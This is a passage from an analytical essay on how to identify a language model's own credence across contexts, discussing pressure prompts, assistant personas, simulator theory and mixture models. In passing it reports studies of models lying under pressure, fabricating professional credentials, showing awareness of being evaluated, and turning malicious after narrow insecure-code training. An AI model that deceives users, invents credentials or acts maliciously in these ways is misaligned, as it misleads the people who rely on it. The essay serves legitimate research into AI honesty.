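But credences respond to much weaker evidence than yes-or-no beliefs do. Suppose a model's credence in p is 0.75, and in a pressure prompt its employer insists that p is false. The employer has a motive to say so, but the statement might still carry some information. If the model reasonably thinks the employer is twice as likely to say this when p is false as when p is true, its odds on p fall from 3:1 to 3:2, so its credence falls to 0.60. It would still answer "yes" if it had to choose, so by MASK's standard its belief hasn't changed, even though its credence has changed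 for a good reason. Someone who saw only the new figure couldn't tell whether the model had updated on the employer's statement or changed its answer to please the employer.

Ren and colleagues can mostly keep evidence out of their prompts because they use verifiable facts and avoid widely debated questions. It would be much harder to write a realistic pressure prompt that left a model's credence on a disputed question unchanged.

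### What counts as normal for a model

Philosophers who treat belief as a disposition can explain why pressured answers shouldn't count. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass wrapped in thick padding doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile, because the padding only masks the disposition. Similarly, someone who believes that a shop is closed tends to say so when asked. A threat might keep them from saying so, or make them lie, but on this account it would only mask the belief.

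The account needs some idea of the conditions under which the disposition normally shows itself. For a person, these might include being awake, understanding the question and having no reason to lie. The conditions for a model are less clear.

If "normal" conditions are the usual ones, a question with nothing added may not be normal for a deployed model, because developers often put their own system prompts in front of users' questions.

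The absence of pressure could also mean that the model is in the conditions developers trained it for. This reading favours using the chat template and perhaps the assistant persona. But Smith and colleagues point out that developers also train models to follow system prompts over many turns, so a model that answers as a fact-checker when told to is working as intended.

A third possibility is that conditions are normal if they help the model answer correctly. That would fit the idea that beliefs aim at truth, but the best prompt would probably vary by topic. If the fact-checker were more accurate about medicine and the plain assistant about history, we would have to take the model's medical beliefs from one persona and its historical beliefs from the other.

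Dependence on context alone doesn't refute the view, because a defender can reply that fragility depends on conditions too. A material that shatters in extreme cold may bend at room temperature, and people still call things fragile or tough without much confusion. But the weights that dispose a model to say "yes" to a plain question also dispose it to say "no" when prompted to act as a fact-checker. Since the model has both dispositions, the defender still has to explain why only the first is a belief.

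### The objection that a prompt can change the belief

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether existing tests could show that a deception detector works. Such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. The team objects that many tests establish what a model believes in one context and then assume that it still believes this in another.

In their main example, they gave Google's Gemini a system prompt that identified it as Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and dropped the claim only after extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They conclude that the system prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, so its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

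They rejected the simpler explanation that Gemini was just following instructions, because small changes in the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling the model to stop role-playing restored its usual identity. The same request almost always worked with MASK's system prompts.

That suggests a different problem with MASK: models may treat its scenarios as fiction. In one, the model is a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether particular system prompts were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models judged most of MASK's prompts much less plausible than a set of real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues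 acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself raise suspicion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stage directions without being asked about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) chose MASK's prompts for its experiments because they give models a plausible reason to remark that someone is testing them.

At least one developer, xAI, has changed its grading in response to this kind of problem. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. Under this grading, the dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The card gives no rates under the original grading, so the effect of the change is unclear.

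Smith and colleagues also compared MASK's labels with those of a language model that read each full transcript, and found low agreement. In one transcript, an assistant for a church admits that the staff know about rodents in the building, then invents reassuring details about where the rodents are and who is dealing with them. MASK labels this honest because its proposition is only about whether the staff know. The language model labeled it deceptive, and when Smith and colleagues read transcripts themselves, they often agreed with the language model.

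This disagreement matters to anyone using MASK to label individual lies, but it is little evidence on whether neutral answers reveal beliefs. In the church example, both graders could agree on what the model believed and differ only over which statements to check. One of the clearest mismatches came from Gemma 3 27B on the examples that state the facts in the prompt, and those examples have no neutral questions. Smith and colleagues add that biased labels do less harm when researchers use MASK for its original purpose, comparing models.

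Their broader claim is more damaging to the idea of a privileged context. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour, and that models' beliefs in this sense depend on context far more than those of people or animals. Conversation also provides limited evidence of belief. A person who says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it reveals their doubt, but when a model only talks, there is little except further statements to check its statements against.

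### How a defender could reply

Smith and colleagues accept that in a neutral context it is fairly straightforward to define a belief as a disposition to answer consistently. They doubt whether that belief can be carried over to other contexts. A defender can answer this doubt by separating role-play from evidence.

The role-play objection undermines MASK's count of lies, but not its treatment of the neutral answer as the model's belief. If Gemini is only acting the part of a secret service agent, its answer to the President may not be a lie. But calling this acting assumes that Gemini has some other view of its situation, which it would express out of character.

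The Qwen prompt can count as evidence about which model is running, because system prompts usually come from developers, who ought to know, and a model has few other ways to find out. If Gemini changed its belief for that reason, it responded sensibly to a reliable source. This is why Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that supply evidence. Smith and colleagues could also eventually bring the model back from Qwen to Gemini, but with an empty system prompt they couldn't easily make it act as though it were Qwen.

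This reply holds that a model's own credence in a claim is the one it has before the context supplies evidence about that claim. Evidence can change what the model believes, while roles and pressure change only what it says. The neutral answer has special status because it helps explain the others. Claude Mythos 5.1's claim that the moon landing was faked can be explained by a request, a judgment about harm and a belief that the landing was real. A belief that the landing was faked could not explain its neutral answer.

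This explanation works well for the moon landing, where the model's reasoning draws on the belief. It is harder to apply to the fact-checker in the running example. The prompt might make the model act more doubtful than it is, or it might lead the model to weigh the same evidence more carefully and reach a different conclusion. A tester could tell the model to drop the role and ask about p again. But a return to 0.75 wouldn't show that the model had kept that credence while playing the role, because a model with no underlying credence, whose answers followed the context, would also go back to 0.75. The defender needs evidence that the 0.75 is still present in some form while the model is answering 0.40, either in its written reasoning or in its internal activity.

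## The view that the assistant's answers are the model's own

If a model answers 0.75 to a plain question and 0.40 as a fact-checker, one might prefer 0.75 because a plain question normally brings out the assistant persona. If post-training makes that persona more than just one role among many, its credences might be the model's own. This view is compatible with any prompt, however worded, that keeps the assistant persona in place.

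The argument needs evidence that models treat the assistant differently from other personas, and a reason to think this difference makes the assistant's answers the model's own. Researchers have collected a fair amount of the evidence, but the reason is harder to give.

### Why post-training favours one persona

A base model learns to predict the user's and the assistant's lines in a chat transcript in the same way, and nothing in its training ties it to either speaker. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes how post-training treats the two differently. Developers typically train the model only on the assistant's words and use the user's words as context. They also often reward the assistant's words for qualities other than likelihood, such as completing a task or pleasing human raters.

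Hofweber and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for being correct may give it beliefs. This applies mainly to the assistant's answers, because those can be rewarded for being correct, while predictions of a user's lines only have to resemble what users write.

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for effects of this training in a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

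$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. The type of text and the chat template could explain much of that gap, so the researchers also measured five models' entropy on their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies, while the base version of Llama showed no such pattern. They then had Llama write under each of eight personas and measured its entropy on the results under each persona. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

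The assistant is special in at least one measurable way, the entropy of its output. But that entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next word, and a model can be almost certain that its next word is "probably" without being certain of p.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a representation of the assistant in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, averaged its activity for each role, and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as analysts and reviewers, with the default assistant almost at the professional end. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that end, the model became more likely to take on another identity.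 For example, when prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally gave Alibaba as its developer, but after the push it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

Other results from the same experiments support the view less. Gemma's base model had nearly the same main directions, so post-training seems to have selected a place for the assistant among personas that pre-training had already produced. The models also drifted away from the assistant end when simulated users talked about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, though they mostly stayed there when coding. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

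The sceptical fact-checker would probably be close to the assistant on this axis, since evaluators, examiners and reviewers are among the most assistant-like roles. Yet in the running example the two differ by 0.35 on p, so two personas can be close on this axis and still disagree about a proposition.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest account of what the assistant is. On their account, a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to characters in stories, but they are more cautious about attributing beliefs to the underlying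 model.

Part of the evidence for the persona selection model is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. Language models trained to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who slips vulnerabilities into a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The broad effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions.

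In another example from Marks and colleagues, training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states. They explain that the training raises the model's credence that the Assistant lives in the 19th century. On this explanation, the Assistant believes that there are 38 states, while the model has a credence about the Assistant and presumably still has the information that there are 50. If that is right, the Assistant's answers can differ from what the model itself "thinks".

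An ordinary assistant's answers would rarely differ from the model's own credence. Developers train the assistant to be knowledgeable and up to date, and the best way to predict what such a character would say is to use everything the model has learned. This makes the assistant's answer good evidence of the model's credence, but it doesn't show that the two are the same.

Marks and colleagues don't commit themselves on whether anything lies behind the Assistant. They set out a range of views, and each has a different consequence for the 0.75 in the running example:

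| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What the 0.75 would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | A neutral simulation engine with no aims of its own | The Assistant's credence, with no rival |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks | The credence of the persona it selected |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | The actor's credence, or only a line in the part |
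| Author | A simulated storyteller, or simply a story with its own direction | What the story needs the Assistant to think |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature in a mask) | An agent with aims of its own | Whatever suits that agent |

The router view creates a problem for measuring credences. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would sincerely say he doesn't know, and the user would have no sign that the speaker had changed.

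### Stability, spread and dominance

A persona can be special in several ways. It may be stable, persisting through cues that would change another persona. Its traits may spread into text that it isn't supposed to be writing. Or it may dominate, making the model worse at producing any other perspective. Dominance would support the view most, because a model with only one perspective has no competing credences.

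*When Models Fabricate Credentials* (Diep, 2025) tested whether models still say they are AIs when given a one-line professional role. Sixteen open-weight models answered a sequence of four questions, starting with how they had acquired their expertise, 50 times under each of six system prompts. Another language model classified the 19,200 answers. With an empty system prompt, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of answers. As financial advisers they did so in 60.1%, and as neurosurgeons in 24.1%, often inventing medical training instead. Across the professional roles, individual models' rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%, and model size explained little of the difference.

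When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, the rate rose from 23.7% to 65.8%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 28.3%. Diep concludes that the role suppresses a trained default without removing it. The results fit that reading, and they show at least that the model can still give the other answer while in the role. But the added sentence is also a new cue, since "your true nature" hints that the neurosurgeon is only a role. The case is also unusual because the role directly contradicts the proposition that the model is an AI. A fact-checker prompt doesn't contradict p, so there may be no suppressed answer that permission to be honest would bring out.

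There is some evidence that the assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message proposing a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task Claude prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same preference across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave each side about half.

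The assistant's preferences may show up in other text because they belong to the model as a whole, or because the assistant's traits leak into that text. Neither explanation helps much with identifying the model's credences. The assistant would presumably answer "50%" if asked about a fair coin, so its preference spread to the other text, but its credence did not.

In informal trials with two other models, a researcher supplied the start of a user's message and let each model continue it. The results were mixed. Qwen 3 32B mostly kept the user's voice, including broken English, though it may have drifted slightly towards the assistant's more polished style. When the message began to describe how to build a bomb, the model continued with dangerous content far more readily than it would in the assistant's turn. But phrases typical of its reasoning, such as "Okay, I'm trying to figure out",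 also appeared in the user's messages.

Gemma 4 31B could hardly write as a user. It either repeated one word endlessly or switched to answering as the assistant. This looks like dominance of the assistant role, and more intensive post-training may be the cause. The model could also have simply failed at a task it was never trained to do. A better test would check whether Gemma's answers to factual questions stay the same when a system prompt gives it another role.

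### Whether other personas use the assistant as a reference

The assistant might also stay active while another persona is speaking. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each persona, as well as the unmodified assistant, then judged whether it had written each summary. On average, the assistant gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, and 0.05 to having written the pirate's.

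The assistant's judgments followed a simple pattern. The more a persona's internal activity differed from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed its text (a correlation of −0.88). The obvious guess is that a pirate likewise claims text from personas close to the pirate, but similar measures worked poorly for distinctive personas. A comparison with the assistant predicted their claims better:

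$$\Delta H = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{evaluator}}(\text{text})$$

Suppose a summary produces an entropy of 1.5 when the model reads it as the assistant and 0.9 when it reads it as the pirate. The larger this difference, here 0.6, the more likely the pirate is to claim the summary as its own, whoever wrote it. To test whether the assistant was special as a reference, Asvin G. replaced it in the formula with each of the other 22 personas. For 7 of the 8 most distinctive evaluators, the assistant was among the best three of the 23 references. For evaluators that resembled the assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd.

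Asvin G. speculates that the model compares "I wrote this" with the alternative that the assistant wrote it. That alternative would always be available if a persona prompt works by shifting the model away from the assistant. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. When Asvin G. used the pattern to predict the judgments of held-out personas, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual judgments.

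Even so, this result comes closest to supporting the view, because the assistant seems to serve as a standard for style even when the pirate is answering. But none of the personas judged whether a claim was true, so the experiment doesn't show that the pirate's credences also start from the assistant's.

### Whether a model is its persona or predicts it

The 38-states example suggests that a model might give a wrong answer because it predicts that its persona would give one. Researchers tested this directly by training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents, which stated that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief and made clear that the belief is false. In one version, the false belief was that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor (a helper molecule) for a particular enzyme. They then asked the model 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the fact itself. They used system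 prompts that identified the model as Qwen, told it to role-play Qwen, or identified it as Claude, and they also tested it with no system prompt.

A model that only predicts its persona should give the false answer when the prompt names Qwen and the true answer otherwise. If there is no separate predictor behind the persona, the model should give the true answer in both cases, since a persona that wants to be accurate has no reason to repeat a known mistake.

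Under every prompt, the model learned to say that Qwen3 has the false belief. It gave the false answer itself more often when the prompt named Qwen, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen. This effect was much weaker for dangerous falsehoods, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them. They had expected a stronger effect, and concluded that the model is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3, though to some extent it behaves like a predictor.

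They also note that "You are Qwen3" may work as an implicit instruction to act as the documents describe. In that case the test is weaker evidence about prediction, but it still raises a difficulty for the view, because the model answered as a helpful assistant both with no system prompt and with one that named Qwen, but its answers differed between the two. A proponent would have to say which assistant's answers are the model's own.

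### Why a strong default may be an artefact

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions to study six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a difference. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side or the other, then tested them on questions held out of training.

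When trained on example answers, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, even if they had leaned the other way before. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. As training continued, the models also lost the ability to take the opposing side when told to. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed that side, not because they refused.

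A short round of further training taught Llama-3.1 to match answers to perspectives again. Its abilities to recognise and to adopt the opposing side both rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same.

The mathematics of reward training shows why the strength of a default can be misleading. In the idealised case, if answer A earns Δ more reward than answer B, training changes the odds between them as follows:

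$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \, e^{\beta \Delta}$$

Here P₀ is the probability before training, and β is a setting that developers raise to let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model starts out evenly divided on p, and "yes" earns slightly more reward because a small majority of raters prefer it. If the factor on the right is 3, the model ends at 0.75. If the developers double β, the factor becomes 9 and the model ends at 0.90. If they halve β instead, it ends at about 0.63. The evidence for p and the raters' opinions are the same in all three cases, so the different results don't reflect how well supported p is.

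A model with a collapsed default can therefore seem to hold a conviction without having weighed anything. These models kept their answers partly because they could no longer describe the alternative, which someone with a considered view can usually do. By the same reasoning, Gemma 4's inability to write as a user might reflect damage to its ability to take other perspectives more than the strength of the assistant's perspective.

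This argument has limits. Dierking and colleagues trained their models on a single one-sided signal to isolate its effect, and they don't present these models as typical of deployed ones. They also studied values, where both answers were reasonable. If raters reward correct answers to factual questions, training pushes the model towards the truth. Llama also kept its default after it recovered the opposing perspective. This slightly supports the view, since a default that persists when the model has a working grasp of the alternative looks more like an opinion.

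### From a special persona to the model's own credence

Even if the assistant is special, developers decided what it would be like. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants for its model and says its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Developers don't usually pick the assistant's opinions one by one, and Anthropic reports that its character training tried to instil broad traits rather than narrow views. But broad traits affect credences too. If developers had trained a more sceptical assistant, it might have answered the plain question with 0.40, and given 0.75 only when a system prompt specified a more trusting character. On this view, 0.40 would then be the model's own credence, even though pre-training had supplied the same information about p.

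One reply to the complaint that the assistant's credences have an arbitrary origin is that upbringing shapes human beliefs too. A woman raised in another country might have had different opinions about religion or politics, but nobody concludes that the opinions she has aren't hers. This is a good reply, because if an arbitrary origin kept a belief from being someone's own, people would have few beliefs of their own.

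But the woman never had the other upbringing and doesn't hold the opinions it would have given her, whereas the model can still answer as the fact-checker. The comparison with upbringing explains how a credence can be the model's own despite its history, but it gives no reason to discount the fact-checker's credence.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an essay prompted by a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, gives a reason to favour the assistant over other characters a model can write. Chalmers had argued that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realises Kennedy. The essay answers that the assistant is a far more accurate self-model. A system that took itself to be Kennedy would keep encountering Python interpreters and find that it knew nearly every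 common programming language, whereas one that takes itself to be an AI assistant finds that its experience mostly fits that belief.

That asymmetry is real and supports the assistant's beliefs about what it is, but it doesn't extend to most other propositions. An AI can be a sceptical fact-checker without being wrong about itself, so the assistant's accuracy about itself doesn't favour a credence of 0.75 over 0.40. The essay accepts that developers can freely choose many of the assistant's traits.

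Other writers doubt that a persona's mental states become the model's. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas, including the assistant, are fictional characters generated by the model, and that the opposing realist view can't explain how training would give the model the persona's mental states. On this account, asking for the model's credence and getting the assistant's is like asking a novelist for an opinion and getting a line of dialogue. The line may still reveal something about the novelist's beliefs, because a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will probably give that mistake to a character who is supposed to know chemistry.

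The model might also have settled attitudes that differ from the assistant's. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research proposal, distinguishes three possibilities: a persistent self that differs from the assistant, a self that is essentially the assistant, and no consistent self. The assistant's credences are straightforwardly the model's only if the second is true. The proposal cites hints of the first, such as models describing their goals differently when they reply in a format that post-training didn't cover. That is weak evidence, since an unfamiliar format might bring out another persona. A more promising suggestion is to measure how much further training it takes to remove a trait, on the guess that the most central traits are the hardest to remove. Researchers could try the same with credences, though default collapse suggests that heavy training might make a credence hard to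 remove without making it more the model's own.

Finally, the assistant gives both 0.75 and 0.60 in the running example, so a proponent would have to accept a range of credences. That range would need limits, because a long emotional conversation can gradually move a model away from the assistant, and nobody has a principled way to say when the model no longer answers as the assistant. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities tied to conversation threads. On that account, different credences given by the same assistant in two conversations could belong to two different entities.

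## The view that every context gives one perspective among many

Anyone who privileges a context has to explain what makes it special, such as a standard wording, the absence of pressure or the presence of the assistant. Pluralists hold that no context deserves this privilege. They take the three numbers in the running example to be three perspectives on p, with no further fact about which one is the model's own. Several arguments lead to this view. They are easy to confuse, but an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

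### The role-play argument

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. When a student gets an exam question wrong, people conclude that the student hasn't mastered the course, and they don't blame the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student, governed by the same laws, may get the question right. The essay likewise distinguishes the simulator, the model with its one fixed rule for continuing text, from simulacra, the characters that appear in the text. On this view, a credence in p belongs to a character, just as knowledge of the course belongs to a student.

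Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. The simplest kind of chatbot is a base model given a hidden script before the conversation, which describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model continues the script in character. Shanahan and colleagues therefore call it "role-play all the way down", meaning that the assistant is a role too, and removing the script would not reveal a performer with opinions of its own.

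Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked who the world champions are, it names France, the winners in 2018. They deny that the model believes this. In their view, it is playing a truthful and well-informed person from 2018, who would believe it.

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) also rejects the picture of a model as an individual with its own values, partly because apparently irrelevant changes, including a change of language, can alter the values a model expresses. But it also proposes to measure how well a prompt can induce a chosen perspective in a given model, and leaves open that some models shift less than others. If they do, some models could be more like individuals than others.

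One objection to the role-play argument is that a model could have opinions of its own behind the characters it plays, as an actor does. Janus had seen no evidence of such an agent and treated it as an unnecessary hypothesis. Janus argued that an agent that wanted to predict text well should try to make the text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Training on prediction doesn't encourage any of this, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next.

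This reply counts against there being an actor with goals, but something can have credences without goals. Conjecture's essay also argues that a good predictor can surpass every writer it learned from, and that a prompt may fail to bring out what the model "actually" knows. So a model may contain information that none of its characters has yet expressed. A pluralist can answer that information is not yet an opinion, since a library with fifty conflicting books about p has no credence in p.

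Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and said that the effect of further training was unclear. Later experiments suggest that a model keeps many of the characters that the base model could play. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personality traits. Researchers extracted these directions from copies of a base model saved early in its training. Pushing the finished, post-trained model along them still changed the same traits. Post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed but did not create new directions for them.

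Working in the opposite direction, Lu and colleagues took the axis that separates the assistant from other personas in post-trained models and steered base models towards its assistant end. The base models then tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful kinds of people. This is further evidence that the assistant developed from characters the models could already write.

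The assistant's origin as a character doesn't show that all characters have equal standing. A defender of the assistant can agree that it began as one role among many and maintain that post-training made it more than that. The role-play argument puts the burden of proof on the defender, who must identify a difference that matters for credences.

### The mixture argument

A prompt may also leave open which character is speaking. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it may name a different object. Similarly, they suggest, a model doesn't commit to one character but maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. (A model that reasons privately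 before answering could write down an object first, as they note. That would commit it for the rest of the game, but a fresh start might produce another object.)

If x is the context and c ranges over the characters, the probability of "yes" is then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{yes} \mid c, x)$$

Suppose a bare prompt calls up one character with a weight of 0.3 and a credence of 0.9 in p, and another with a weight of 0.7 and a credence of 0.2. If each says "yes" with a probability equal to its credence, the model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, which is not the credence of either character.

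Someone could still hold 0.41 as a credence. A patient who hears 0.9 from one doctor and 0.2 from another, and trusts the second more, could reasonably settle on it. But the patient gives more weight to the doctor who is more likely to be right, while the model gives more weight to the character who is more likely to appear in a text like this one. If people who doubt p write most of the documents that open with "Is it the case that p?", the doubter gets a high weight whether or not the doubts are justified. So 0.41 may be a poor candidate for an opinion about p even if it predicts the next word very well.

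A defender of privileged contexts could look for a text whose continuation hardly depends on who wrote it. Janus points out that some predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, concern the state of the world more than anyone's character. A questioner could give a base model the beginning of an answer key, so that the next word depends on whether p is true. Suppose the model's information supports p to degree 0.80 and it treats the key as 95% reliable. It should give "true" a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, which is close to 0.80. For a base model, this is a better candidate for a privileged context than a plain question. It works less well when the evidence on p is mixed, because real answer keys rarely cover such questions, and the model would have to infer what sort of author had written this one.

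A questioner can test the mixture argument by asking the model in the example for a number. If the argument is right, about 30% of replies should be near 90% and about 70% near 20%, with few near 41%. Replies from a single character with a credence of 0.41 should cluster around 41%. Under the mixture argument, answers within a conversation should also depend on one another. A "yes" makes the confident character more likely, so the probability of a second "yes" to an equivalent question rises from 0.41 to 0.66, while after a "no" it falls to 0.24. The spread of the numbers is the better test, since a single character might repeat its first answer to be consistent.

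There is some direct evidence that models keep track of such weights. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which pretrained models read a growing list of first-person statements that one of three personas would make. The researchers described each model's internal state as a blend of three directions, one for each persona, with coefficients that add up to 1. The coefficient for the correct persona ended at 0.96 on average. The coefficients aren't strictly probabilities, because the method allowed negative values. The researchers also couldn't check them against the correct weights, because nobody knows what weights a pretrained model gives to personas before it reads any statements. The mixture argument needs those starting weights to establish what a bare prompt calls up.

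### Why the mixture fits assistants less well

A base model learns to predict text by unknown authors, and when the author's identity is uncertain, the best prediction is a weighted average like the one above. Post-training weakens this reasoning because it adjusts the probabilities to earn reward, so they no longer have to be estimates of who is writing. It also concentrates the weight on one character.

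Asvin G. found signs of this concentration using text that a model had written in three roles. Asvin G. ran the model on each text twice, once under the matching role prompt and once under "You are a helpful assistant", and recorded the surprise at each token. Surprise is higher when the model gives a token a lower probability. It began much higher under the assistant prompt than under the role prompt, then fell towards the role-prompt level over several dozen tokens. Asvin G. interprets this as weight moving from the assistant to the role as evidence builds up.

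To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, and each token is 1.2 times as likely under the role as under the assistant. The odds are level after about 16 tokens, and after 30 they favour the role by about 12 to 1. The observed pattern fits this account, but surprise might also fall because any unusual style becomes easier to predict once the model has read some of it.

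A plain question contains little evidence for any role other than the assistant, so the assistant would keep most of the weight. If the assistant has a weight of 0.95 and a credence of 0.75, and another character has a weight of 0.05 and a credence of 0.20, the output is 0.72, close to the assistant's own credence. For a post-trained model, the mixture argument therefore does little to weaken the view that the assistant's answers are the model's own.

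The problem could return on a smaller scale, because the persona selection model allows for uncertainty about what the Assistant is like. An output of 0.75 could be an even mixture of a cautious assistant at 0.60 and a confident one at 0.90. To check for this, a questioner would again have to look at the spread of reported numbers.

### The conditional argument

Another argument for pluralism doesn't involve characters. A language model produces probabilities only given a context, so it may have no credence in p without one.

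The usual formula for conditional probability seems to rule this out:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}$$

Textbooks often define the probability of p given q as the probability of both divided by the probability of q, which makes every conditional probability depend on unconditional ones. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that this formula isn't even an adequate analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every assignment of probabilities gives some genuine possibilities a probability of zero, an infinitesimal or vague one, or none at all. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads if someone tosses it is 1/2, even if the claim that someone will toss it has no probability. The formula can't give that answer, because it has no probability to divide by. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that some philosophers, Hájek most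 prominently, therefore take conditional probability as the basic notion. If they are right, a model could have a credence in p given each context without having a credence in p apart from those contexts.

The comparison with language models is imperfect because Hájek's conditions are propositions, such as "someone tosses the coin", whereas a model's condition is a string of text. The instruction to be a sceptical fact-checker doesn't state a fact that makes p less likely, so the resulting 0.40 isn't obviously a conditional credence in p. The argument takes from Hájek the point that conditional probabilities can exist without unconditional ones, but this doesn't establish whether a model's probabilities are like that.

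In one respect they are not. A base model does give whole texts a probability that depends on no earlier text, apart from a marker that shows where a text starts. It is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

One could use these probabilities to average the model's confidence over contexts:

$$cr(p) = \sum_x P(x)\, cr(p \mid x)$$

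If the three contexts in the running example have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.635. The average falls to 0.51 if the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. It depends heavily on how common each kind of text is, which has no bearing on whether p is true. For a post-trained model, the weights are also hard to interpret, since developers typically don't train it to predict prompts. A questioner could avoid choosing weights by reporting the whole interval from 0.40 to 0.75, but an interval isn't a single credence.

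A defender of a default context can reply that human credences are conditional too. A woman's credence that it will rain depends on everything she has learned, yet everyone still counts it as her own. Training is a model's nearest equivalent to her past, so the model's own credence would be the one it has when conditioned on its training and as little else as possible. This is probably the best argument for a default context. But the questioner still has to use some words, and the two plain questions in the running example give different credences, 0.75 and 0.60.

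### Whether a near-empty input supplies the missing prior

An input with almost no content might show what a model brings to every context. Kwon and Zou gave several model families short, neutral openings, and the families had clearly different preferences in what they wrote. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent topic was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek often wrote about religion, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions.

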